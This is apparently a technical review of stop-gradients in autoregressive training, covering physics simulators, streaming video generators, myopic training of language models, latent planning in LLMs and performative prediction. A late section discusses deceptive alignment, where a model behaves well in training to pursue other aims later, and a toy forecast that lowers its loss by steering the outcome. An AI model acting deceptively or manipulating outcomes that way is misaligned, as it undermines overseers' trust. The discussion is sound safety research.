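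*HERO* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) hints at what exposure alone can do. It compares a standard neural simulator with a pushforward version over 200 steps. The pushforward version lost accuracy later, but its error then grew in much the same way. In terms of the bound, this would be consistent with smaller early errors and little change in L.

### Can a model learn the right sensitivity without long gradients?

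Other recent studies confirm that rollouts help but don't establish whether the gradient matters. Lee, Menne and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Neural Surrogate Architectures for Autoregressive Prediction*, trained networks to simulate the inside of a lithium-ion battery. Training on 10 steps instead of one cut one network's final error after 300 steps by 70%, and two other types of network diverged without rollout training. Lee and colleagues credit the multi-step gradients, but they did not test a detached version. Exposure to the network's own outputs could produce a gain of that size by itself, since List and colleagues' 33,000-parameter network for predicting chaotic waves improved by 79% with detached rollouts.

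*Accelerating high-order energy-stable discontinous Galerkin solver using auto-differentiation and neural networks* (2025) also reports that longer rollouts through a differentiable flow solver made simulations more stable, but it too lacks a comparison run with stop-gradient.

Extra computing time doesn't explain the benefit of rollouts either. *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back* (2026) describes a test in which networks trained on shorter rollouts received more updates, so that all the networks trained for about the same processor time. One-step training improved substantially, but the networks trained on longer rollouts still had the best long-range accuracy.

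Janvier and Meunier (2026), in *Unrolled gradients in disguise*, ask what a rollout teaches that single steps don't. Their networks predict a system's rate of change, and a conventional solver turns that into the next state. For two short steps of length Δt from the same starting point, they show that:

```
two-step error ≈ 2·Δt · (error in rate of change)
               + Δt²  · (error in acceleration)
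```

One-step training targets only the first part. The acceleration is the Jacobian of the rate of change multiplied by the rate of change, so reducing the second part, the acceleration error, also corrects how the model responds to a change in its input. Janvier and Meunier add this error to the loss as a penalty and calculate it directly at each data point. For small steps, the result closely approximates the gradient of a two-step rollout without backpropagating through the solver.

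They tested the penalty on networks trained with rollouts of at most five steps. These networks simulated a rotating rigid body more accurately over long runs than networks trained on longer rollouts without the penalty. This version of the penalty requires the true equations, but a related one that uses only recorded data also stabilized the simulations. For chaotic waves, it gave the best results of any method they tried.

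Penalizing a large Jacobian was less reliable. It helped with the chaotic waves but gave the worst results for the rigid body, perhaps because it makes the model less sensitive even where the real system is sensitive. By contrast, matching the acceleration pushes the model's response towards the true one.

These are small systems, and the main tests still backpropagated gradients through the short rollouts. Janvier and Meunier also trained models on a simple oscillator without any rollout, and the acceleration penalty again improved long-range accuracy. If this result holds for large simulators, developers could recover some of the accuracy lost to a stop-gradient without backpropagating later losses through earlier forecasts.

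## Why are video researchers restoring the gradient?

A physics simulator trains against recorded data, so each step has its own target. The video generators in this section are instead scored on each generated video as a whole during training, with no recorded frames to match. Since 2025, developers have usually cut the gradient between one stretch of video and the next, mainly to save memory. Several groups restored it in 2026. Their long videos were generally more coherent, but some also had less motion.

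### How a generator stores its own past

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps. To stream video, the model does this for one short segment at a time, either a single compressed frame or a group of three. At each step it predicts the clean segment, then mixes the prediction with fresh noise at a lower level for the next step. It typically takes four steps per segment, and a five-second training clip has 21 compressed frames.

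The same network then makes one more pass to write the finished segment into its KV cache, the only record of the past it can use when generating later segments. One set of parameters therefore both generates segments and writes memory.

Self Forcing (Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains such a model, the generator, on its own rollouts instead of real video. Two other networks supply the loss. The teacher is a large, frozen video model, and the critic is continually trained to imitate the generator's current output. Both receive a noisy copy of the whole generated video and predict the clean version. *Hindsight Forcing* (An, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives the gradient with respect to the generated video as the critic's prediction minus the teacher's, up to a scale factor. Training therefore moves the video towards the teacher's prediction.

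Self Forcing detaches the cache, so later losses can train how the model reads the past but not how it produced or stored it. *Self Gradient Forcing* attributes this choice to memory limits. With seven segments and four denoising steps each, a full gradient would run back through 28 passes of a large network, plus the passes that write the cache. Training ran out of memory even when only the cache was left attached.

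*dKV Forcing* traces that failure to a programming detail. To save memory, the training code discards most intermediate results and recomputes them during the backward pass. Each recomputation wrote to the cache again, which left another set of intermediate results attached to it. In a test of the generator alone, memory use peaked at 57 GiB, and 42 GiB remained in use after the backward pass. Writing each cache entry only once lowered the peak to 28 GiB. With this fix, keeping the gradient through the cache in full training raised the peak memory use of a generator update from 56 to 62 GiB, and the update took 7% longer.

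Some developers still cut the gradient to save memory. *In-Context Forcing* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps several caches at different noise levels and blocks the gradient through all of them, so it can move idle caches out of GPU memory.

### Training how the model writes its memory

Developers can stop the gradient at different points between an earlier segment and a later loss:

| Where the gradient stops | What later losses can train |
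| --- | --- |
| At the stored keys and values | how later segments read the cache |
| At the finished segment | also how the network writes the cache |
| Nowhere between the segments | also what the earlier segment shows |

Self Forcing stops the gradient at the stored keys and values. In February 2026, *Solaris* (Savva, Michel and colleagues, 2026) moved the stopping point back to the finished segment, for a model that simulates Minecraft from two players' viewpoints. Self Gradient Forcing did the same for text-to-video models in July. It runs the whole rollout without gradients and records the segments. It then feeds the recorded segments through the network again, in parallel, letting gradients flow through the calculation that produces the stored keys and values but not into the segments themselves.

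Raters preferred the long videos from Self Gradient Forcing in all ten comparisons, which together included more than 1,900 human judgments. Its lead over Self Forcing was between 30 and 49 percentage points. Five-second videos were about equally good.

However, the motion score often fell. This score, called dynamic degree in the VBench benchmark, is roughly the share of clips with substantial movement. In one-minute videos generated frame by frame, it fell from 87 to 57 for one starting model and from 49 to 27 for another, but rose from 65 to 73 for a third. *Self Gradient Forcing* argues that a high score can be misleading because scene jumps and deforming objects also count as motion.

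That can't be the whole explanation. *dKV Forcing* also tested five-second videos, which leave little time for a scene to fall apart. In those videos, switching from a detached cache to Self Gradient Forcing lowered the motion score from 84.0 to 59.4, but the overall quality score only from 84.8 to 84.1.

### Two jobs for the same weights

Generating a segment and writing it to memory can require different changes to the same parameters. To measure this conflict, *dKV Forcing* split the gradient of a model near the end of training into the part from generating segments and the part that later segments send back through the cache. The cache part was 1.04 to 1.06 times as large as the generation part. The cosine between them was -0.08 to -0.14, which means they were nearly at right angles and slightly opposed.

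This is a mild conflict. If two gradients have equal size and a cosine of -0.1, a small step along their sum still gives each job 90% of the improvement it would get from a step along its own gradient. After the optimizer rescaled the gradient for each parameter, the cosine was about -0.22, so the conflict is somewhat larger in practice.

Su, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SGF+*, found the same conflict independently. They tested 128 prompts at four noise levels, and the cosine was negative in all 512 cases. In the network's two main types of layer, the average gradients were 104° and 106° apart (cosines of about -0.25 and -0.28).

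As with the optical-flow models, opposing gradients alone don't prove harm. Both studies also detach the finished segments, so they measured a conflict between generating and writing, not between how good an early frame looks and how useful it is later.

Better evidence comes from giving the writer its own parameters. dKV Forcing does this with a small add-on that increases the model's size by 0.9% and is active only when the model writes to the cache. A more expensive version uses a second copy of the whole network as the writer. The table shows results for one-minute videos generated frame by frame, as averages over three training runs with the standard deviation between runs:

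| Training method | Overall quality | Aesthetic score | Motion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detached cache | 78.7 ± 0.8 | 52.7 ± 1.4 | 76.5 ± 19.0 |
| Self Gradient Forcing | 78.0 ± 0.7 | 56.2 ± 1.4 | 38.5 ± 6.9 |
| Small separate writer | 79.1 ± 1.4 | 62.8 ± 0.4 | 21.8 ± 17.5 |
| Full separate writer | 80.2 ± 1.1 | 64.9 ± 0.6 | 26.0 ± 18.2 |
| Small writer, off in half of training rollouts | 81.2 ± 1.8 | 59.8 ± 1.3 | 71.4 ± 34.5 |

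Separate parameters made the videos look better but didn't bring the motion back. With all available runs included, the motion score fell from 74.9 to 38.7 under Self Gradient Forcing, a gap of more than three standard errors, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. With three-frame segments, however, the score was 50.6 with a detached cache and 48.4 with Self Gradient Forcing, a difference well within the variation between runs.

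Later losses may train the writer to store memory that is easy to copy, because repeating the last frame reliably keeps the video consistent. In Self Gradient Forcing, the videos almost froze when the layers that produce keys and values trained 50 times faster (motion score 4.0 ± 3.2), which fits this explanation.

*dKV Forcing* suggests that the generator comes to rely on the improved memory. To counter this, the paper switches off the small writer in a random half of the training rollouts, so the generator must also work without it. This restored the average motion score, but not reliably. The mean was 71.4 with a standard deviation of 34.5, which would fit two runs near 91 and one near 32.

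A video with little motion is easier to keep looking good, so part of the gain in aesthetic score could come from reduced motion. To check, dKV Forcing compared pairs of videos with the same prompt and similar amounts of motion. It still scored 4.1 points higher on aesthetics than Self Gradient Forcing at one minute and 5.8 points higher at four minutes.

SGF+ uses two full sets of parameters, which doubles the generator from 1.4 to 2.8 billion. Su and colleagues trained it on five-second clips and report that it can generate continuously for up to 24 hours. Their results for one-minute and four-minute videos show a similar trade-off:

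| Video | Method | Aesthetic score | Motion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 s, three-frame segments | Self Forcing | 58.1 | 93.5 |
| | Self Gradient Forcing | 65.4 | 64.2 |
| | SGF+ | 66.6 | 63.9 |
| 240 s, frame by frame | Self Forcing | 61.4 | 67.0 |
| | Self Gradient Forcing | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| | SGF+ | 64.0 | 54.0 |

With three-frame segments, restoring the gradient accounted for most of the change in motion, and separating the parameters made little further difference. With frame-by-frame generation, most of the loss of motion came when the parameters were separated. Su and colleagues also argue that incoherent movement inflates the older methods' motion scores.

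### Training what earlier frames show

Two methods from late 2026 also let later losses adjust the content of earlier segments. Connected Self Forcing, from October, first runs and scores a detached rollout. It then reruns a later segment to compute the gradient of its loss with respect to the stored keys and values, reruns the cache writing to carry that gradient back to the earlier segment, and reruns the denoising that produced the earlier segment. The gradient stops there, so it doesn't have to pass through every segment in between.

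*Connected Self Forcing* reports the highest average of six quality and consistency scores for all three starting models, at both one and four minutes. The gains are small. For one starting model at one minute, the average was 85.4 for Self Forcing, 85.6 for Self Gradient Forcing and 85.9 for Connected Self Forcing.

Connecting the gradient across the whole history did not improve the video model further; that version scored 85.3, no better than Self Forcing. But in a one-dimensional forecasting test with known targets, the full gradient gave the best long-range accuracy, and Connected Self Forcing came close. Halving the strength of the added gradient in the video model gave the lowest quality average, 84.3, and the highest motion score.

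Hindsight Forcing, from November, avoids the reruns with a straight-through gradient, here applied to video segments instead of sampled words:

```
reused = detach(final) + α · (estimate - detach(estimate))
```

Here `final` is the segment after all four denoising steps, and `estimate` is the clean segment that the network predicted at one randomly chosen step, the only step that the training code keeps for the backward pass. The factor α scales the returning gradient and is normally 1.

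In the forward pass, the bracket is zero, so later segments read `final`, as they will when the model is in use. In the backward pass, `detach(final)` contributes nothing, so the gradient at `reused` goes to `estimate`, multiplied by α, and trains the denoising step that produced the estimate.

The gradient is approximate unless the chosen step is the last, because the formula treats any change in the estimate as if it reached the final segment unaltered. After the first step, for example, the next input is about 6% estimate and 94% fresh noise, so the network still has to generate most of the detail.

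An and colleagues tested the parts of their method on five-second videos:

| What later losses train | α | VBench total | Motion score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither writing nor content | none | 85.0 | 84.7 |
| Writing only | 0 | 84.0 | 73.3 |
| Writing and content | 0.25 | 83.3 | 51.7 |
| Writing and content | 0.5 | 83.5 | 52.8 |
| Writing and content | 1 | 85.7 | 92.2 |
| Writing and content | 1.5 | 84.0 | 68.9 |

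Training only the cache writing made the videos worse than detaching the cache. Adding the content gradient at full strength gave the best result, with more motion than any other version. An and colleagues conclude that later losses should train both the writing and the content.

The other rows make that conclusion less certain. As α rises from 0 to 1.5, the motion score falls, jumps by 39 points and falls again, which is hard to explain as a steady effect of the gradient. An and colleagues don't report how much the score varies between training runs. In the frame-by-frame tests of dKV Forcing, the standard deviation of the motion score was between 7 and 35 points, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

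The same caution applies to their comparison with SGF+. An and colleagues measured a motion score of 92.2 for Hindsight Forcing and 55.0 for SGF+. They trained SGF+ for only 150 updates from a different starting model, whereas Su and colleagues used 700 updates for segments of the same size. Short training is probably not the main reason for the low score, because Su and colleagues themselves got only 62.8 for five-second videos.

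Hindsight Forcing's advantage also shrinks in longer videos. At one minute, its motion score was still 89.1, but its image quality was 61.9, below the 68.9 for SGF+ and the 68.1 for the detached method it builds on. When An and colleagues changed the training so that each GPU chose its own denoising step, image quality rose to 69.7 and the motion score fell to 75.0, still well above the 45.2 they measured for SGF+.

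### What would count as distortion?

Later losses distort a weather model's forecast for Monday if they move it away from the best estimate of Monday's temperature. A generated video segment has no such target. The teacher and critic process the whole video at once, so even with a stop-gradient between segments, the direct gradient on the opening segment depends on how well it fits the later ones.

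In this setting, the stop-gradient can cause a distortion of its own. Suppose the model generates two segments, the second slightly brighter than the first, and the loss penalizes only the difference between them:

```
first segment:   x1 = b            b = 0.6
second segment:  x2 = x1 + d       d = 0.2
loss:            (x2 - x1)²
```

With the full gradient, training lowers d to 0 and leaves b at 0.6, because raising b would brighten both segments equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. If x1 is detached before the model uses it to generate the second segment, the gradient ignores b's effect on that segment. Brightening the first segment then seems to close the gap, so training raises b to 0.8 while it lowers d. Both versions reach zero loss, but the detached version changes the opening segment unnecessarily.

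The full gradient can also distort the opening. Yang and colleagues write the training objective as a KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's range of videos is from the teacher's. For two segments, this measure splits exactly into two parts:

```
mismatch of the whole video = mismatch of the first segment
                            + average mismatch of the second, given the first
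```

Suppose half of the teacher's videos open with a still scene and half with a moving one. The generator continues still scenes perfectly, but its continuations of moving scenes have a mismatch of 2. If it keeps the openings half and half, the total mismatch is 1. The total is lowest, at 0.57, when only 12% of its openings are moving scenes. If the generator could continue both kinds perfectly, the half-and-half mix would give the lowest total.

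An and colleagues likewise point out that limited motion makes a video easier to continue, but in their own test, motion increased when the gradient from later losses could reach the content at full strength. In the one-minute tests of Connected Self Forcing, the method had a lower motion score than Self Forcing with two starting models (50 versus 70 and 44 versus 57) and a higher score with the third (60 versus 44). These results don't show that restoring the gradient consistently reduces motion.

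The opening frame is a more direct check because it doesn't depend on earlier video. Su and colleagues noticed that in a few videos, the first frames looked worse under Self Gradient Forcing than under Self Forcing. Self Gradient Forcing detaches the content of earlier frames, so any harm must come through the shared parameters.

In Minecraft, the players' commands determine much of what each frame should show, so generated video can be checked for accuracy. Savva and colleagues trained their model with and without the gradient through the cache, keeping the finished frames detached in both versions. With the gradient, the images looked more realistic in all five tests but were less accurate in three, even though no later loss could reach the frames' content directly. The share of videos that correctly showed a player's movement fell from 79% to 68%, and accuracy in two tests of whether players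 reappeared correctly after turning away and back fell from 73% to 63% and from 49% to 38%. Accuracy rose from 16% to 21% in a building test and barely changed in a test of whether the two players' views agreed. The published error margins cover repeated grading of the same videos, not repeated training.

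## Do language models prepare for later tokens, and what if they cannot?

Developers of language models mostly don't have to decide whether to stop gradients through the model's own outputs, as developers of video models do. Ordinary pretraining uses teacher forcing, in which the model reads tokens (words or parts of words) from existing text instead of its own predictions, so no later loss can adjust a predicted token through its value.

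A comment on the 2023 forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* gives an example. Suppose a model has to output the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and then the eleventh, 89, but its second step is too weak to work out 89 from scratch. The first step could output 55.0000000000034, which includes the ninth number, 34, in the decimals. The second step would then only have to add 55 and 34. But under teacher forcing, the second step receives a plain 55, so training never rewards the first step for adding the extra digits.

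Gradients from later losses can still reach earlier positions through the hidden states. Attention in each layer reads keys and values computed from earlier positions' hidden states, so training also shapes those states to help later predictions. In the forum post's example, a language model given a text that begins "The Eiffel Tower" immediately starts retrieving facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is".

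### Pre-caching or breadcrumbs

Simple probes can often predict later tokens from a model's hidden states, and Wu and colleagues consider two explanations. Under the pre-caching hypothesis, the model computes some things because they will help later, even though they are useless at the current position. Under the breadcrumbs hypothesis, the features that best predict the next token also happen to help with later ones, so the model needs no special preparation.

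The two hypotheses correspond to different parts of the gradient. Give each position i its own copy of the parameters, θi, with all copies equal, and let Lj be the loss at position j. Then:

```
gradient = sum over all positions i, and all j from i onwards, of ∂Lj/∂θi
```

These terms form the same triangular grid as the terms of a rollout. On the diagonal, where j = i, each position's computation contributes to its own prediction. Only the off-diagonal terms can reward pre-caching. A text of 64 tokens has 64 diagonal terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones.

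Myopic training drops the off-diagonal terms. Wu and colleagues call the shared parameters θ* myopic if they satisfy this condition:

```
θ = θ* minimizes the sum over i of
    Li(earlier positions computed with θ*, position i computed with θ)
```

In other words, with the past held fixed, no other parameters would predict the next token better on average. Minimizing the ordinary loss over θ would not give this result, because changing θ would also change the past.

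Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training converges to such a point if the losses are smooth and strongly convex and predictions depend more on the parameters at the current position than on those at earlier ones. The b - 3x model, which diverged under a detach, fails the last condition because an error in b has three times as much effect through the earlier forecast as it does directly. The losses of real transformers aren't convex, so the theorem doesn't guarantee convergence for them.

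### Detaching the past inside attention

A position's attention reads its own hidden state as well as earlier ones, and only the earlier ones should lose their gradient. Wu and colleagues' method handles all positions in parallel. In simplified code, where `diag` keeps a matrix's diagonal and sets everything else to zero:

```python
past = h.detach()                          # h: hidden states, one row each
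k, v = h @ Wk, h @ Wv                      # for reading the same position
k_past, v_past = past @ Wk, past @ Wv      # for reading earlier positions

scores = q @ k_past.T + diag(q @ k.T - q @ k_past.T)
A = softmax(causal_mask(scores))           # attention weights
out = A @ v_past + diag(A) @ (v - v_past)
```

The attached and detached versions contain the same numbers, so both `diag` corrections are zero in the forward pass. In the backward pass, they restore the gradient through each position's attention to itself. Later losses can still train the matrices `Wk` and `Wv`, which Wu and colleagues treat as part of how the later position uses earlier ones, but not the computation that produced an earlier `h`.

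### A task that requires preparation

To check that off-diagonal terms can teach a model to prepare, Wu and colleagues built a task that is very hard without preparation. At each of 64 positions, the model receives a random number x and a switch z, which is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The target at position n is:

```
if z = 1:  sin(10·x[n-1]) + sin(10·x[n-2]) + ... + sin(10·x[n-10])
if z = 0:  x[n]
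```

The sine of the current number may help with any of the next ten targets, but never with the current one. A two-layer transformer can compute one sine per position in its first layer and add up the ten stored sines in its second. Without this preparation, a single layer has to compute ten sines at once from the raw numbers.

The table shows the losses, divided by p because the hard case occurs with that frequency. A model that always answers zero scores 1.26.

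| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The normally trained models almost solved the task, while the myopically trained models did little or no better than always answering zero. Linear probes could recover the sine of the current number from the normally trained models' first-layer hidden states, even at p = 0.01, where there is a 90% chance that no later position will use it.

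Multiplication also benefits from preparation. Wu and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the normal model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

They then padded five-digit numbers with extra zeros, which gave the models more positions to compute in but no new information. The normal model improved, while the myopic model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%. Padding zeros are trivially easy to predict, so myopic training doesn't teach the model to compute anything else at those positions.

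### What GPT-2 loses on ordinary text

Ordinary text may not require this much preparation. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million texts of 64 tokens and compared four versions. They scored each version by cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the true token.

| Version | What each position reads from earlier ones | Cross-entropy |
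| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | the model's own hidden states | 3.28 |
| Myopic | the model's own hidden states, detached | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | hidden states of the frozen normal model | 3.26 |
| No past | nothing | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is the difference between the first two rows, 0.12, which means the normal model typically gives the true token about 13% more probability than the myopic model does. Reading earlier positions lowers the normal model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model gets 1.93 of that reduction, or 94%, without being trained to prepare for later positions. Most of the benefit of reading earlier positions therefore seems to come from breadcrumbs.

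A small myopia gap can coexist with a large trade-off. By preparing for later tokens, the normal model might lose a lot of accuracy at each position and gain back only slightly more at later ones. The locally myopic model tests for this because it reads the normal model's prepared states but uses its own computation only to predict the next token. Its advantage over the normal model is only 0.02, so preparation seems to reduce the normal model's next-token accuracy very little. This could be an underestimate, since the formal measure uses the best possible locally myopic model and Wu and colleagues had to train one.

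At the beginning of a text, the myopic model predicts better than the normal one. It can spend all its computation on the next token, and the lack of preparation doesn't hurt it because there are almost no earlier tokens to read. The myopic model soon falls behind as the normal model accumulates prepared states.

### Does the gap grow with scale?

Larger models have more spare capacity to prepare for later tokens. The forum post describes informal experiments at the AI company Conjecture with four normal and four myopic transformers, ranging from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Myopia reduced performance very little at the smallest size and more at larger ones, but the post gives no numbers.

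Wu and colleagues found the same trend in Pythia, a family of open language models, with the gap growing steadily from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch, so they fine-tuned normally trained models with either normal or myopic training. The myopic versions therefore began with whatever pre-caching the originals had learned and may have kept some of it, which would make the measured gap too small. The texts were again only 64 tokens long, so the experiment couldn't measure preparation over longer distances.

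The closest replication found a much larger gap in a much smaller model. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained four-layer transformers on simple children's stories. Over ten runs, the loss averaged 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training, a gap of 0.76. Their data and models differ from those of Wu and colleagues, and they also seem to stop the gradient at a different point. They describe stopping it after the keys and values, so later losses can't train how the model computes keys and values from earlier hidden states. This may explain part of why the gap is larger.

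One of their toy tasks shows why even a simple calculation can depend on pre-caching. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half repeats whichever token most often followed the letter A. A two-layer model can solve this by using its first layer to mark every token that comes right after an A, and its second to count the marked tokens. The marks don't help predict anything during the random half, and the myopic models failed to learn the task. Pre-caching here only means storing the marks, and doesn't require the model to anticipate any particular later token.

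Rofin and colleagues also found that the myopic story models represented grammatical categories about as well as the normal ones, so simple syntax doesn't seem to need pre-caching. They then removed individual features from the hidden states of Gemma 2, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, and compared the effects on the next token and on later tokens. Features that mainly affected later tokens contributed less than others to a linear predictor of tokens up to five positions ahead. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation for why probes can read future tokens.

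### Separating the two jobs

If preparation and prediction compete for the same computation, a model should improve when each has its own. Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026), in *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, tested this without cutting any gradient. They inserted an extra prediction token after every text token. The hidden states at the text tokens stayed in the cache for later positions to read, while those at the prediction tokens were dropped after 64 positions. A control model had the same extra computation but used the prediction tokens for both preparation and prediction.

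| Parameters | Standard | Control | Separated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 53 million | 3.107 | 3.086 | 3.065 |
| 379 million | 2.648 | 2.611 | 2.591 |
| 1.68 billion | 2.458 | 2.410 | 2.390 |

The separated model had the lowest loss at all five sizes tested, and its lead over the standard model grew from 0.042 to 0.068. But its lead over the control stayed at about 0.02, so the growth seems to come from the extra computation. Its lead over another control, which keeps both kinds of hidden states in the cache, grew from 0.008 to 0.021. The two jobs appear to compete, but it is unclear whether they compete more in larger models.

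Later losses still train the stored states here, as they do with the separate cache writers in video generators. The result therefore suggests an alternative to myopic training for developers who want to devote computation to the next token without losing the benefits of preparation.

### Planning in newer models

Researchers studying larger models look for planning inside trained networks instead of retraining them without the off-diagonal terms. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) call something planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to produce that word and also shapes the words leading up to it.

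In their simplest test, the model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". Among Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it should. Switching off its internal features for "accountant" made "an" less likely. *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?* (2026) similarly reports that when a model was about to write "a" or "an", a probe's top five guesses for the word after the article were right about 90% of the time in the best layers, meaning that one of the five was the correct word.

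This kind of planning doesn't require pre-caching, because the model has to anticipate the later word to predict the article. Myopic training would therefore reward this planning too.

Rhyme is a better test because the rhyming word comes many tokens later. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed its internal representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. This changed the middle of the line as well as the rhyme.

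Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models by adding a vector to one hidden state near the end of the first line of a couplet, to steer the model towards a different rhyme. This changed both the rhyme and the words before it, even in models with 1 billion parameters, and they conclude that such planning is universal. They also removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model complete the rest. It still chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the words before the rhyme had already made it more likely.

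Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. When they pushed the larger models towards a new rhyme, the models produced it about 40% of the time, but the words before it didn't make that rhyme any more likely.

Where the rhyme information is stored may explain part of the disagreement. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, replaced individual hidden states with those from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, a replacement at the line break switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, it had almost no effect, although probes could detect the rhyme there. These two models changed their rhyme only when Ma and Rui replaced the hidden state at the last word of the first line. They seem to retrieve the rhyme from that word when generating the end of the second line, instead of preparing it at the line break. Maar and colleagues chose whichever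 position worked best for each model, so some of their successful interventions may have changed the model's record of the first line instead of a plan for the second.

Planning is harder to find outside poetry. In general text, Ma and Rui's probes could not predict the token eight positions ahead any better than guessing from word frequencies. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that information about later tokens faded steadily in models trained on artificial grammars but lasted longer in models trained to find paths through a graph.

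None of these studies compares a model with a myopically trained copy, so they can't show whether later losses produced the plans. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may weaken the pressure to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an", so the model can predict "accountant" next. They expect reinforcement learning on the model's own tokens to create more of this pressure.

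### What a myopic model would guarantee

The forum post proposed stop-gradients in attention out of concern about deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model whose only goal is its next prediction should have no reason to accept a loss now for a benefit later. Wu and colleagues add that such a model may be easier to interpret if everything it computes at a position helps predict the next token.

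Under myopic training, no later loss can directly reward an earlier position for giving up accuracy to prepare a more useful hidden state. The model can still compute what might happen later when that helps it predict the next token. For example, predicting a chess player's next move may require working out the opponent's replies.

Myopic training also doesn't ensure that every computation serves the next token. All positions share the same parameters, so a feature that is useful at one position can appear at others where it isn't. Rofin and colleagues showed this with a task in which the most common token so far matters only in the second half of a sequence. Myopic models with shared parameters represented that token during the first half better than myopic models with separate parameters for each half.

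According to the forum post, a myopic training objective also doesn't guarantee a myopic model. Training selects for accurate predictions, and a network could make them while pursuing longer-term aims of its own. Even a model without such aims can produce harmful plans if it accurately predicts the words of people who seek power.

The post distinguishes myopia from consequence-blindness, or ignoring how a prediction affects the world. Ordinary pretraining on human text already encourages consequence-blindness, with or without stop-gradients, because the text is fixed in advance. That assumption begins to fail when the training text includes the output of earlier models.

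## How does this compare with forecasts that change what they forecast?

A newspaper's forecast that a bank will fail can change whether the bank fails, because depositors react to it. A stop-gradient can remove the reward for steering the outcome, but the predictor must still be trained on a target that changes with the forecast.

### Data that depend on the model

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave this problem its standard mathematical form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In their opening example, a bank estimates that a loan applicant is likely to default and charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on the predictions of a model with parameters θ. In ordinary training, this distribution is the same for every θ.

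A forecast can change the inputs as well as the outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues also simulate credit scoring, where applicants change details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. In the simulation, these changes don't affect who repays.

There are two ways for a model to be the best one when the data depend on it:

```
performatively stable:   no other θ has a lower average loss
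                         on the data that θ* brings about, D(θ*)

performatively optimal:  no other θ has a lower average loss
                         on the data that it brings about itself, D(θ)
```

A model is stable if retraining it on the data it has brought about returns the same model. An optimal model has the lowest loss after the world has reacted to it, which it may achieve partly by making the world easier to predict. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) relates the two definitions to game theory. A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium, where each side responds as well as it can to the other. An optimal model corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, where one side moves first, taking the other's reaction into account.

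### A forecast that lowers its own loss

Suppose the newspaper publishes a probability p that the bank will fail, and the true probability then becomes:

```
q = 0.2 + 0.3·p
```

A forecast of 0 leaves the bank with a 20% chance of failing, and a forecast of 1 raises it to 50%. The only forecast that is still correct after depositors react is the fixed point, where p = 0.2 + 0.3p, so p = 2/7, or about 0.286.

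Squared error compares p with the outcome, which is 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The expected loss has two parts:

```
expected loss = (p - q)² + q·(1 - q)
                inaccuracy  uncertainty of the outcome
```

If q were constant, the forecast could change only the first part, and p = q would be best. Here the forecast also changes the second part, which is smaller when q is closer to 0 or 1.

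| Forecast p | True probability q | Inaccuracy | Uncertainty | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| 0.125 | 0.2375 | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.194 |
| 0.286 | 0.286 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.250 |

The forecast with the lowest loss is 0.125, which leads to a true probability of 0.2375. This forecast is 11 percentage points too low, but it calms depositors and makes the outcome more certain, which reduces the loss by more than the error adds.

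In this case the misleading forecast also saves some banks. For a weaker bank, with q = 0.5 + 0.3p, it causes additional failures. The fixed point is 0.714, but the forecast with the lowest loss is 0.875, which raises the true probability of failure from 0.714 to 0.7625. This happens because expected squared error can be reduced by making the outcome more certain, whether that outcome is survival or failure.

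### Where the stop-gradient goes

The derivative of the expected loss splits into an accuracy term and an influence term:

```
full gradient     = 2·(p - q)  +  0.3·(1 - 2p)
detached gradient = 2·(p - q)
```

At p = 0.125, the two terms are -0.225 and +0.225, so the full gradient is zero. At the fixed point, the accuracy term is zero and the influence term is +0.129, so training with the full gradient would lower the forecast.

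To remove the influence term, the code treats the world's response as a constant:

```python
q = (0.2 + 0.3 * p).detach()
loss = q * (1 - p)**2 + (1 - q) * p**2
```

The detach is on the target's side of the loss, as in temporal-difference learning.

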